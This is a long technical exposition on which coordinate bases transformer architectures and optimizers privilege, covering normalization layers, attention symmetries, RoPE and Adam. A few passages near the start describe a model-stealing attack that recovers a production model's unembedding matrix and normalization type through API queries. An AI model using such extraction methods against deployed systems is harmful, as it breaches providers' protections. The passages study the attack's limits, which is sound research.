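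Suppose Ax/‖Ax‖ = Bx/‖x‖ for every nonzero x. Then Bx always points the same way as Ax, so A⁻¹B maps every vector to a multiple of itself. Only constant multiples of the identity do that, so B = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into the first equation gives ‖Ax‖ = ‖x‖/c, so A is a rotation multiplied by a constant. If ε is above zero, that constant must be 1.

Without normalization, any invertible change of basis would be allowed, because only linear maps act on the stream. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves both cases to establish what an attacker can learn by querying a model. Its attack recovers the unembedding matrix up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. No attack of this kind can recover it exactly, because a model with a rotated stream gives the same answer to every query.

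### LayerNorm singles out one direction

Adding the same number t to every coordinate of x doesn't change LayerNorm's output, because centring removes it. After a rotation R, x + t**1** becomes Rx + tR**1**, where **1** is the all-ones vector. If R**1** is not a multiple of **1**, LayerNorm generally gives different outputs for Rx and Rx + tR**1**, and no later invertible matrix can map them to the same vector. Such a matrix can therefore undo the rotation only if R**1** is a multiple of **1**, which means R**1** must be **1** or −**1** because rotations preserve length. Conversely, any rotation that meets this condition commutes with the centring matrix M, and so with centring and scaling together.

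LayerNorm's outputs before the bias span only d − 1 dimensions, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* uses this to identify the type of normalization from a model's output scores alone. The method subtracts the average score vector, which cancels the bias, and counts the independent directions that remain. The count was d − 1 for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. It was also d − 1 for ada and babbage, two OpenAI models that could be queried only through an API.

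LayerNorm's centring and scaling single out one direction, but this alone does not create a privileged basis. In three dimensions, that direction is (1, 1, 1), and rotating a vector around it before centring and scaling gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. A 60-degree rotation sends (1, 0, 0) to (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), which mixes all three coordinates. It sends the earlier example (4, 1, 1) to (3, 3, 0), which LayerNorm maps to (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). Applying LayerNorm first and then rotating gives the same vector.

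In a wide model, the restriction removes very few free parameters. Rotations of GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream have 294,528, and those that keep the all-ones direction have 293,761, the same number that van Nierop's formula gave for GPT-2.

*KroQuant* (2026) measures how far several kinds of normalization are from commuting with a random rotation in 64 dimensions. The largest error among 2,048 entries was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for LayerNorm. The LayerNorm figure overstates its dependence on the basis. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, removing a different direction changes a typical entry by about 0.18 in 64 dimensions and about 0.02 in 6,656. This fits the weak dependence that led Elhage, Lasenby and Olah to replace LayerNorm before rotating their model.

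The all-ones direction also stops being special if we move the centring from LayerNorm into the weights. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) does this by multiplying the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream by M. The entries of each stream vector then average zero, so replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm doesn't change the model's output. *GLF-Q* (2026) gives the same algebra for image transformers, where the position embeddings and biases also need centring. The converted model allows any rotation of the stream.

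Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the stream to align its coordinates with the directions of greatest variance, then deleted the coordinates with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while preserving 99% of its zero-shot performance.

### Gains before a sublayer

In most current models, normalization comes just before a sublayer, which first multiplies the normalized vector by a matrix W. With gains, W receives Dn(x), where n(x) is the scaled vector and D is the diagonal matrix of gains. We can drop the gains by replacing W with WD, and fold LayerNorm's bias β into the sublayer's bias b, which becomes b + Wβ with the original W. This doesn't change the stream, since the gains apply only to the copy that the sublayer receives. Replacing WD with WDRᵀ then undoes any rotation R of n(x).

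For example, let the RMSNorm gains be 2 and 1 and let W have the single row (1, 1). Multiplying the gains into W gives the row (2, 1). If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the row (0.71, 2.12) gives the same output for the rotated vector. For x = (3, 4), the output is 2.83 in both cases.

This differs from Sweeney's result that separate gains usually allow only reorderings and sign flips, because Sweeney requires the normalized vector to rotate along with the stream. A rotation R would then turn the gain matrix D into RDRᵀ, which a model can store as a list of gains only if it is diagonal. This rules out any rotation that mixes coordinates with unequal gains. Sweeney checked five released models and found up to 345 coordinates with tied gains in a single normalization layer, but no two coordinates whose gains matched in every layer.

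If we only need to preserve the model's output, we can rotate the activations without changing the gains. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* does this by replacing W with WDRᵀD⁻¹. The added factor DRᵀD⁻¹ undoes the gains, rotates back, and reapplies the gains, so W receives the same input as before. Unequal gains before a sublayer therefore don't privilege the axes, although they complicate tools that copy coordinates from one model to another.

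Tied embeddings are an exception. The final normalization comes just before the unembedding, and in a tied model, rotating the embedding E to RE turns the unembedding into EᵀRᵀ. The unembedding therefore can't become EᵀDRᵀ, which would absorb both the gains and the rotation. If the embedding spans the whole stream, the new gains D′ have to satisfy RᵀD′R = D, which brings back Sweeney's restriction. A tied model with unequal final gains thus has a privileged basis, which goes away if the two matrices are stored separately.

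### Gains after a sublayer

Some models normalize a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Google's Gemma 2 uses RMSNorm on both the input and the output of each sublayer, while the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 uses it only on the output. No matrix comes between the output norm's gains and the stream.

Suppose a sublayer writes to a stream with two coordinates, and its output gains are 2 and 1. Scaling puts every output on a circle of radius 1.41, and the gains stretch the circle into an ellipse. Two points on it are (2.83, 0) and (0, 1.41). If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the sublayer has to write (2, 2) and (−1, 1) instead. With new gains g₁ and g₂, the sublayer can only write points (a, b) with

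(a/g₁)² + (b/g₂)² = 2.

The ellipse passes through (2, 2) only if 1/g₁² + 1/g₂² is 0.5, and through (−1, 1) only if that sum is 2. No gains satisfy both conditions, and changing the weights inside the sublayer doesn't help, because they only determine where on the ellipse the output falls.

With d coordinates, the outputs lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere whose axes are the native axes. A rotation that mixes coordinates with different gains tilts the ellipsoid, and no choice of gains produces a tilted one. This assumes that the sublayer's outputs cover enough of the ellipsoid to determine its shape. An MLP with more neurons than stream coordinates can do this, but a single attention head can't, because it writes to only a small subspace.

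How strongly the basis is privileged depends on how much the gains differ. If they are all equal, the ellipsoid is a sphere and every rotation is allowed. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves this for RMSNorm with one gain shared by all coordinates. With gains of 1.01 and 0.99, the rotation symmetry is no longer exact, but a rotated model could come very close to the original.

The original transformer normalized the residual stream after each addition, which causes the same problem, because the gains multiply a vector that the residual connection carries forward. *QuaRot* (2024), a method that rotates models so that they can run on 4-bit numbers, therefore assumes that normalization comes before each sublayer, and it absorbs the gains before rotating. In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024), Tran, Vo and colleagues study blocks with LayerNorm on the sublayer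 outputs. They use only permutations of the model's coordinates and leave the full set of symmetries to later work.

### Normalization that acts on each coordinate

Batch normalization, common in image networks, averages across examples instead of across coordinates. It subtracts each coordinate's mean over the batch and divides by that coordinate's standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues note that multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number therefore doesn't change the output.

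Batch normalization divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the batch. This privileges the native axes during training, because no fixed next matrix can compensate for a rotation in every batch. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates both have a standard deviation of 1 in one batch. They still do after a 45-degree rotation, so the next matrix only has to rotate back. If their standard deviations in another batch are 3 and 1, both rotated coordinates have a standard deviation of 2.24, and the next matrix would also have to correct for dividing by 2.24 instead of by 3 and 1.

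After training, batch normalization uses fixed averages and standard deviations, so it is a linear map plus a constant, and the next matrix can absorb any rotation. LayerNorm never becomes linear, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, because it computes a new standard deviation for every token. *KroQuant* reports an error of 1.3 for batch normalization, larger than LayerNorm's, but its test can't detect this difference because it doesn't let the next matrix adjust.

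In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced normalization with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which applies tanh(αx) to each coordinate, where α is a learned number. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) write in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that DyT performs competitively in several kinds of transformer.

Like normalization, DyT keeps a sublayer's inputs from growing too large, but the length of its output depends on the input's direction. With α = 1, it maps (2, 0) to (0.96, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) to (0.89, 0.89). The two inputs have the same length, but the outputs have lengths 0.96 and 1.26. RMSNorm without gains would give both outputs a length of 1.41.

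With DyT, the argument about tanh layers also applies to the residual stream. Tanh commutes only with rotations that reorder coordinates or flip their signs, so the matrices that read the stream cannot compensate for any other rotation. A transformer with DyT therefore has a privileged basis in its residual stream, while one with RMSNorm before each sublayer does not. Bird's experiments with autoencoders suggest that training might gather activations along the basis directions or between them, but those autoencoders were small and had no residual stream.

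### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

Scaling is LayerNorm's only nonlinear step, so replacing r(x − μ**1**) with a constant turns LayerNorm into a fixed linear map plus a bias, which can be merged into the next linear layer. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this to the smallest GPT-2 model by fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so they removed one at a time and trained briefly after each removal. They set each constant to the average standard deviation at removal, and added a penalty for differences in standard deviation between tokens.

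Kanavalau and colleagues instead gradually removed all the chosen normalization layers at the same time. Each layer computes a weighted mixture of normalization and a fixed linear map, and all the layers share a single weight on normalization that falls from 1 to 0. The table compares the loss of both methods on web text with that of GPT-2 models that received the same further training with LayerNorm intact.

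| GPT-2 size | LayerNorm kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All but the final one removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 3.058 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.755 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.628 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.514 |

The gap in loss is small, but longer training did not close it in the experiments of Baroni and colleagues. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, their XL model had an average loss of 130, against about 2.4 for the original. A few sequences caused nearly all of this difference, since the median losses were 1.09 for their model and 1.01 for the original.

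Kanavalau and colleagues explain that the final normalization matters most because it keeps the length of the last residual vector from affecting the token scores. Without it, a longer vector gives larger scores, so training can lower the loss by lengthening the vector whenever the model already ranks the right token first. A penalty that keeps the length near a fixed target prevents this growth. Their XL model without any normalization had a loss of 2.65 on the Pile.

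They also gradually removed normalization while training small models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch. Keeping only the final normalization raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%. Neither group has tested a large recent model, and Kanavalau and colleagues describe the extreme activations of such models as an open question.

### What removal does for interpretation

Normalization makes a model harder to interpret even though it privileges no axes, because the effect of each component depends on the length of the whole vector. For example, if the residual stream is (3, 4) and one attention head contributed (0, 4), RMSNorm gives a first coordinate of 0.85. Without the head, the stream is (3, 0) and the normalized first coordinate is 1.41, so the head changed the first coordinate even though it wrote only to the second.

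Direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate how much a component contributes to each token's score, ignores this effect by treating the scale as constant. Baroni and colleagues tested its estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by subtracting each head's output before the final LayerNorm and measuring the change in score. The estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily zero because the path from the residual stream to the scores is linear.

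Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt. Its errors were about the same with and without LayerNorm, so they probably come from the model's other nonlinearities.

Removing LayerNorm also disables some of the model's mechanisms, so the resulting model is an imperfect stand-in for the original. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but affect all token scores about equally. They act mainly by lengthening the residual vector, so that the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less certain. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing any of the three strongest at its average activation raised the loss, but doing so had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also more confident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

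*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removes LayerNorm to make exact proofs easier. The model was the size of GPT-2 Small and already had a simpler attention function and leaky ReLU neurons. Removing all 25 of its LayerNorms raised the loss by 0.0087. After replacing some attention heads with short programs, Somani proved that a three-connection circuit chose the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. The proof covers only the modified model.

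Removing every normalization layer also lets the weights absorb any invertible matrix applied to the residual stream, including one that changes lengths and angles. Two directions at right angles could become nearly parallel without changing the predictions, so the architecture no longer gives meaning to their cosine similarity. The GPT-2 models probably keep most of the geometry they learned with LayerNorm, since Baroni and colleagues trained them for at most 800 further steps. Keeping the final normalization, as Kanavalau and colleagues prefer, limits the freedom to rotations again.

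## Which bases attention layers single out

Elhage and colleagues listed an attention head's queries, keys and values as having no privileged basis, and its attention pattern as having one. This follows from the formula for a head in the attention layers of 2021, but some later designs give queries and keys more structure.

### One head as a formula

Let x_i be the normalized residual vector of token i. The head computes a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i, each with d_h coordinates. Token i's score for token j is

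s_ij = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j)/√d_h = x_iᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x_j/√d_h.

The softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern, A_ij = exp(s_ij)/Σ_m exp(s_im), and the head adds

Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

to the residual stream of token i. In a language model, the sums cover only token i and the tokens before it.

The query and key matrices appear only in the product W_QᵀW_K, and the value and output matrices only in W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call these products the QK and OV circuits. They point out that one could compute a head without any queries, keys or values, though very inefficiently. With Muse Glimmer's dimensions, W_QᵀW_K has 44 million entries, while W_Q and W_K together have 1.7 million.

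For any invertible matrix S, we can replace W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with S⁻ᵀW_K (S⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Sᵀ) without changing W_QᵀW_K. We can also replace W_V with TW_V and W_O with W_O T⁻¹ for any invertible T without changing W_O W_V. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 5, and the first coordinate contributes 3 of it. If S has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), the query becomes (2, 3) and the key becomes (1, 1). The dot product is still 5, but the first coordinate contributes 2. The model behaves the same in both cases, so it makes no sense to ask what a single coordinate of a query, key or value does.

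Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts how many parameters this makes redundant. Each head has d_h² redundant parameters in its query and key matrices and another d_h² in its value and output matrices. If H heads divide the width of the residual stream equally, 1/(2H) of the layer's parameters are redundant, which is half for one head and a sixteenth for eight.

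Morrow also shows that a bias added to the keys has no effect, because it adds the same number to all of token i's scores and the softmax depends only on the differences between them.

### What the softmax fixes

Because of the same property of the softmax, the entries of the attention pattern can't be mixed. The scores (2, 0) and (3, 1) both give the pattern (0.88, 0.12). Rotating the scores by 45 degrees turns them into (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, 2.83), which give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). No invertible matrix applied after the softmax can map both of these patterns back to (0.88, 0.12). The entries can't be reordered either, because no weight matrix acts across tokens to undo the change. Each entry A_ij therefore has a fixed meaning, which is how much token i takes from token j.

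Each head applies its own softmax, so mixing coordinates from different heads can change how the heads attend. Suppose two heads have queries and keys with one coordinate each. A token has a query of 2 in the first head and 0 in the second. It can attend to token a, whose keys are 1 and 0, or to token b, whose keys are both 0. The first head gives token a 0.88 of its attention and the second gives it 0.5. If we treat the two heads' coordinates as one vector and rotate the queries and keys by 45 degrees, the scores for token a still add up to 2, but each head now has a score of 1 and gives token a 0.73. In a single head with two coordinates, the same rotation would change nothing, because only the sum enters the softmax.

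Tran et al. (2024) proved that other weights can't compensate for such mixing. If the outputs of any number of heads with different QK products add up to zero for every sequence of every length, then every head's OV product is zero. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives such a sum, so every head in one layer must have a counterpart in the other with the same QK and OV products. If a product has full rank, any two ways of splitting it into factors of width d_h differ only by an invertible matrix.

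The complete list of symmetries is therefore short. We can reorder the heads, and for each head choose one S and one T. The proof has these conditions:

1. The heads are no wider than the residual stream.
2. Every QK and OV product has full rank, meaning as many independent directions as the head's width allows.
3. No two heads in a layer have the same QK product.
4. The two layers agree on all possible inputs.

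Almost all random weights meet the second and third conditions. Two heads with the same QK product have the same attention pattern, so only the sum of their OV products matters, and different pairs of OV products can give the same sum. If a head's key matrix is zero, its query matrix can be anything. The fourth condition is stricter than a trained model needs, since the model only receives normalized vectors that come from text. The theorem covers only a single layer, and nobody has proved a complete list for all the layers of a deep transformer.

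### Subspaces instead of axes

In an attention layer with 32 heads of width 128, each with its own keys and values, concatenating the heads' weighted averages of values gives a vector of 4,096 coordinates. Changing the weights can compensate for any rotation within one head's block of 128 coordinates, but not for a rotation that mixes blocks. The architecture therefore privileges the 32 subspaces but no axes within them. An MLP's hidden layer is the special case in which every block has one coordinate.

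Researchers can study head 12 of an attention layer as a unit because the layer's function determines its heads, apart from their numbering. The function does not determine the coordinates within a head, so coordinate 40 of head 12 is not a unit in this sense.

The bases inside attention heads differ from one training run to another, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. They retrained the first attention layer of six-layer image and text classifiers from different random starting weights, keeping everything else frozen. They averaged the weights of two such models in varying proportions and measured how much worse the mixtures performed than the two models. Matching the order of the heads still left 41 to 96% of this penalty. Also applying the best rotation within each head left 10 to 16%, and further adjusting the matrices left 7 to 12%. Most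 of the mismatch therefore came from different bases inside the heads.

Rotations may be nearly enough partly because training keeps the query and key matrices balanced. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ. This difference therefore stays small if training starts from small weights. Only rotations preserve an exact balance between the two matrices. In a language model trained with ordinary steps, they found that the balance held approximately while the model learned but could deteriorate over a long run.

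### Rotary position embeddings

The formula for an attention head does not depend on the order of the tokens. The original transformer encoded the order by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. Tran and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that this only shifts the attention layer's input and leaves the layer's symmetries unchanged. Many recent language models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which act inside each head.

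RoPE divides a head's coordinates into pairs, so a head of width 128 has 64 two-dimensional planes. In the query and key of the token at position t, it rotates plane m by an angle tθ_m. The frequencies θ_m differ between planes. With the common base of 10,000, the first plane turns by 57 degrees per token, while the last takes about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. The score becomes

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K x_j/√d_h,

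where R(Δ) rotates every plane by the angle for the distance Δ between the two tokens.

Suppose we replace W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with S′W_K. The scores stay the same if SᵀR(Δ)S′ = R(Δ) for every Δ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) solves this equation by first setting Δ = 0, which gives S′ = S⁻ᵀ, as before. Substituting this gives R(Δ)S′ = S′R(Δ), so S′ must commute with every rotation that RoPE applies.

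A matrix that moved part of the first plane into the second would have to give the same result whether the vector turned at the first plane's speed before the move or at the second plane's speed after it. This is possible for every distance only if the two speeds are equal. Within one plane, the matrices that commute with rotations are rotations combined with a positive scale. A reflection doesn't commute with them because it reverses the direction of turning, and this rules out even swapping the two coordinates of a pair, since a swap is a reflection.

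A head of width 128 therefore keeps one angle and one scale for each of its 64 planes, or 128 free numbers for the queries and keys instead of 16,384. Tran and colleagues prove that no other freedom remains, under conditions similar to those for heads without RoPE. Planes that shared a frequency could still mix with each other. The values don't rotate with position, so any invertible T is still allowed for them. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that rotates a model's internal axes so that low-precision numbers represent it better, rotates the values but not the queries and keys, because rotations within planes offer too few free parameters to help.

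RoPE thus gives queries and keys a privileged set of planes, distinguished by their frequencies. A plane's contribution to a score is the length of the query's component in that plane, times the length of the key's, times the cosine of the angle between them after RoPE's rotation. The allowed changes don't affect this number. Researchers can therefore meaningfully ask how much of a score comes from fast-turning planes, but not how much comes from one of the two coordinates in a plane.

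### Normalized queries and keys

Large queries and keys produce large scores, which make the softmax put nearly all its weight on one token. To prevent this, some models normalize both vectors before taking the dot product. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) proposed this together with one learned number that scales all the scores back up. Removing that number lowered an English-to-Vietnamese translation model's BLEU score to 24.5 (higher is better), while removing any of the other components tested left it above 31. *IMU-1* (2026) also uses a single learned scale and normalizes with RMSNorm.

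RMSNorm without per-coordinate gains allows every rotation but rules out a separate scale for each plane. Suppose the query and key both equal (1, 1) on two coordinates from different planes. Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's gives (2, 1) and (0.5, 1). The dot product is still 2, but the cosine falls from 1 to 0.8, and the normalized score falls with it. With RoPE, the remaining freedom is one angle per plane and one overall scale each for W_Q and W_K, or 66 free numbers in a head of width 128. The score now also depends on the lengths of the queries and keys, so W_QᵀW_K alone no longer determines the attention pattern.

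Many implementations also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain after normalization, as *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes, with the same gains in every head. Before an ordinary sublayer, the next matrix can absorb these gains, but here the next step is a dot product, which has no weights. Suppose a head without RoPE has two coordinates, with query gains of 2 and 1 and key gains of 1. If the query and key point in the same direction, their score is 4 along the first axis, 2 along the second and 3 on the diagonal. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees without changing the scores would require gains that put the highest score on the diagonal, but every choice of gains puts the highest and lowest scores on the axes.

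With RoPE applied after the gains, the same reasoning holds within each plane. A plane can rotate freely only if its two query gains are equal and its two key gains are equal. Otherwise it can turn only by multiples of 90 degrees, and a quarter turn must also swap the gains. Queries and keys with unequal gains therefore have a privileged basis, unlike the queries and keys in the 2021 classification. How much this matters depends on how far apart the gains are after training.

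| Queries and keys | Changes of axes that keep the scores | What the architecture singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | any invertible matrix | the head's whole space |
| RoPE | a rotation and a scale in each plane | planes |
| RoPE, normalized without gains | a rotation in each plane, one overall scale | planes |
| RoPE, normalized with unequal gains | turns by multiples of 90 degrees in each plane, one overall scale | axes |

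Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) left the query and key gains out of *OPEN-1B*, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, whereas OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 include them. They did this for stability, because the product of the two gains can grow without limit, and they saw it collapse the attention onto very few tokens. Leaving the gains out also leaves the axes within each plane arbitrary.

Some models normalize a layer's whole query vector before splitting it into heads. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compares this with normalizing each head separately. Rotations within each head are still symmetries, because they don't change the length of the whole vector. But the heads no longer work independently. If one head's part of the query grows, the normalization shrinks the other heads' parts, which flattens their attention patterns.

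### Keys and values shared between heads

Muse Glimmer has two sets of keys and values, each shared by a group of 16 query heads. If a group's key basis changes, all 16 query matrices must change in the same way to compensate. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that one S and one T per group are the only continuous symmetries left. Their proof covers heads without RoPE, near full-rank weights that give every head a different QK product.

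At Muse Glimmer's sizes, this leaves four free 128 × 128 matrices per layer, instead of the 64 that 32 separate heads would have. Heads can still swap places within a group, and whole groups can swap places with each other.

Sharing keys within a group of heads doesn't privilege any axes, but it makes the heads' queries comparable. If two heads in the group have the same query for a token, they attend to the same tokens, whatever basis the group uses. With separate keys, equality between two heads' queries isn't meaningful, because changing one head's basis can make them different.

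### Analysis without coordinates

Researchers can avoid arbitrary axes by studying the two products directly. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuwᵀ, where σ is a positive number called a singular value, the vectors u are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors w. For the OV product, each term takes the component of a token's vector along w, multiplies it by σ, and writes the result along u. For the QK product, each term pairs a direction u in the token that attends with a direction w in the token it attends to. A head of width 128 has at most 128 terms in each product.

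Inserting S or T doesn't change these terms, and rotating the residual stream only rotates their vectors with it. If all the singular values differ, the terms are unique, except that u and w can change sign together. Morrow uses this to define a standard version of W_Q and W_K, in which each matrix has perpendicular rows and matching rows of the two matrices have the same length. A head's weights therefore supply natural axes for its queries and keys, even when the architecture doesn't.

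These axes may not match what the head computes, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular even when the features aren't. Suppose a head pairs the direction (1, 0) in one token with a direction c in the other, and (0.71, 0.71) with a direction d, where c and d are perpendicular and have length 1. The singular values are 1.31 and 0.54, and the singular vectors for each token are the normalized sum and difference of its two directions. Each term of the decomposition therefore mixes the two pairings, much as the eigenvectors of a bilinear unit mix its two inputs.

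RoPE adds another complication, since the QK product becomes W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K and its singular vectors can change with the distance between the tokens.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, turns this dependence on distance into a measure of what a head can do. The measure, ρ, is the average of

‖W_Qᵀ(R(Δ) − I)W_K‖²/‖W_QᵀW_K‖²

over the distances Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's maximum context length. Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator measures how much RoPE changes the QK product at distance Δ. If ρ is zero, the head's scores don't depend on any of these distances, whatever the text. A head that mainly uses slow-turning planes has a low ρ, because R(Δ) is close to the identity there except at long distances. Every change of basis that RoPE allows leaves ρ the same, and computing it requires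 only the weights.

Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens in four models. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's probability, so in the sequence "A B … A" it predicts B. The Spearman correlation in the table compares the ranking of heads by ρ with their ranking by induction strength, and would be −1 if the two were exactly opposite.

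| Model | Parameters | Correlation between ρ and induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

This fits an induction head's need to find a match at any distance. Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. The correlations support a strong tendency, but they don't establish necessity. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest heads are spread over almost a third of the range. A low ρ also can't distinguish induction heads from other heads that match content regardless of distance, and Bento tested no other kind of specialization.

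Another limitation of the measure is that adding the same amount to all of a token's scores can change ρ without changing the token's attention pattern. All four models lack biases, but this can happen even without a key bias if the head reads some component of the residual stream that is nearly the same for every token. Bento expects weight decay to keep such components small. The measure would also need to change for models with normalized queries and keys, because their scores depend on more than the QK product.

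Bento used ρ to choose which heads to modify with YaRN, a method that slows down the rotary frequencies so that a model can handle longer texts. In Mistral-7B with a stretch factor of 4, modifying all heads raised perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while modifying only the half with the highest ρ raised it to 12.92. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 5.44 without YaRN, 162.96 with all heads modified and 130.34 with only that half modified. The unmodified model can already handle texts of these lengths, so the test measures the damage YaRN does, not any gain on longer texts. Bento doesn't report results for modifying a random half of the heads, which might also do less damage than modifying all of them.

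## How optimizers, dropout and other per-coordinate operations single out axes

Trained models have residual-stream coordinates with unusual statistics, although most transformer architectures allow any rotation of the stream. The cause must therefore be in training.

Suppose a model starts from independent Gaussian weights, and training a rotated copy of it always gives a rotated copy of the result. Every rotated version of the starting weights is as likely as the original, so every rotated version of the final model is equally likely too. The native axes could then stand out only by chance, so if they stand out in model after model, some part of training must depend on them.

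### One step of Adam

Training computes the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves the weights against it. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a small number η, the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with the gradient from one batch of data at a time. Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by

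−η · m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. Adam corrects both averages for starting at zero, so on the first step m equals the gradient g and v equals g². The ratio is then 1 or −1, and every weight moves by η however small its gradient is.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (1, 0.1). Ignoring the minus sign, gradient descent steps along (1, 0.1) and Adam steps along (1, 1). If we rotate the space by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78). Adam again steps along (1, 1), which becomes (√2, 0) when rotated back. So Adam moves both weights equally if it runs in the original frame, but only the first weight if it runs in the rotated one. Gradient descent steps along (0.64, 0.78), which rotates back to (1, 0.1), so the rotation doesn't change its step.

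The same calculation applies to a matrix W that reads from the residual stream. Rotating the stream by R replaces W with WRᵀ and its gradient G with GRᵀ, so every row of the gradient rotates. A gradient descent step then gives (W − ηG)Rᵀ, which is the updated matrix from the unrotated network, rotated in the same way.

Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that no fixed nonlinear function φ, applied to each entry of the gradient, passes this test. Rotating the gradient (a, 0) by an angle θ gives (a cos θ, a sin θ). The update passes only if φ(a cos θ) = φ(a) cos θ for every a and θ, and only a linear φ satisfies this. Adam's first step uses the sign function, which is nonlinear and so fails. Adam still allows reorderings and sign flips, as a tanh layer does, because squaring removes signs and isn't affected by the order of the entries.

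The dependence on axes can last until the end of training. According to *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025), a linear classifier trained with SGD on separable data approaches the solution with the largest margin for a fixed Euclidean length of the weight vector, while Adam approaches the one with the largest margin for a fixed largest absolute coordinate. For the single data point (1, 0.1), the SGD solution points along (1, 0.1) and the Adam solution along (1, 1), the same directions as their first steps.

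### Training two rotated copies

Attention heads allow a direct test, because rotating a head's query and key matrices together doesn't change what the head computes. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started as the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but one started with its heads' queries and keys rotated. Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷, to measure how far two models diverge from rounding errors alone.

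After a single step with Adam, the outputs of the rotated pair differed by about 10,000 times as much as those of the perturbed pair. By the end of training, the products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56% of their size. With SGD, the rotated pair stayed as close as the perturbed one, and the same happened with "scalar-Adam", which divides every weight's update by one shared number. Adam's training path therefore depends on the axes in which a head's queries and keys are stored. The experiment doesn't test whether those axes end up with recognizable meanings.

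Singh also used nine optimizers to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. The optimizers that pass the rotation test all had smaller errors than those that fail it. However, a version of Adam that passes the test but gives different rows different step sizes closed only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. So most of the gap came from uneven step sizes, which an optimizer can have without depending on the axes.

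Adam's axes are useful for training. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse with Adam after a random rotation of the space of all its weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that training suffered more when the rotation mixed more of the weights. These rotations can mix unrelated weights, such as an attention weight and an MLP weight. Rotating only the residual stream is much milder and does not hurt training.

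### Heavy tails in the residual stream

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues set out to explain Tim Dettmers's finding that some residual stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features lay along arbitrary directions, a large feature would be spread over all d coordinates, each getting about 1/√d of its size.

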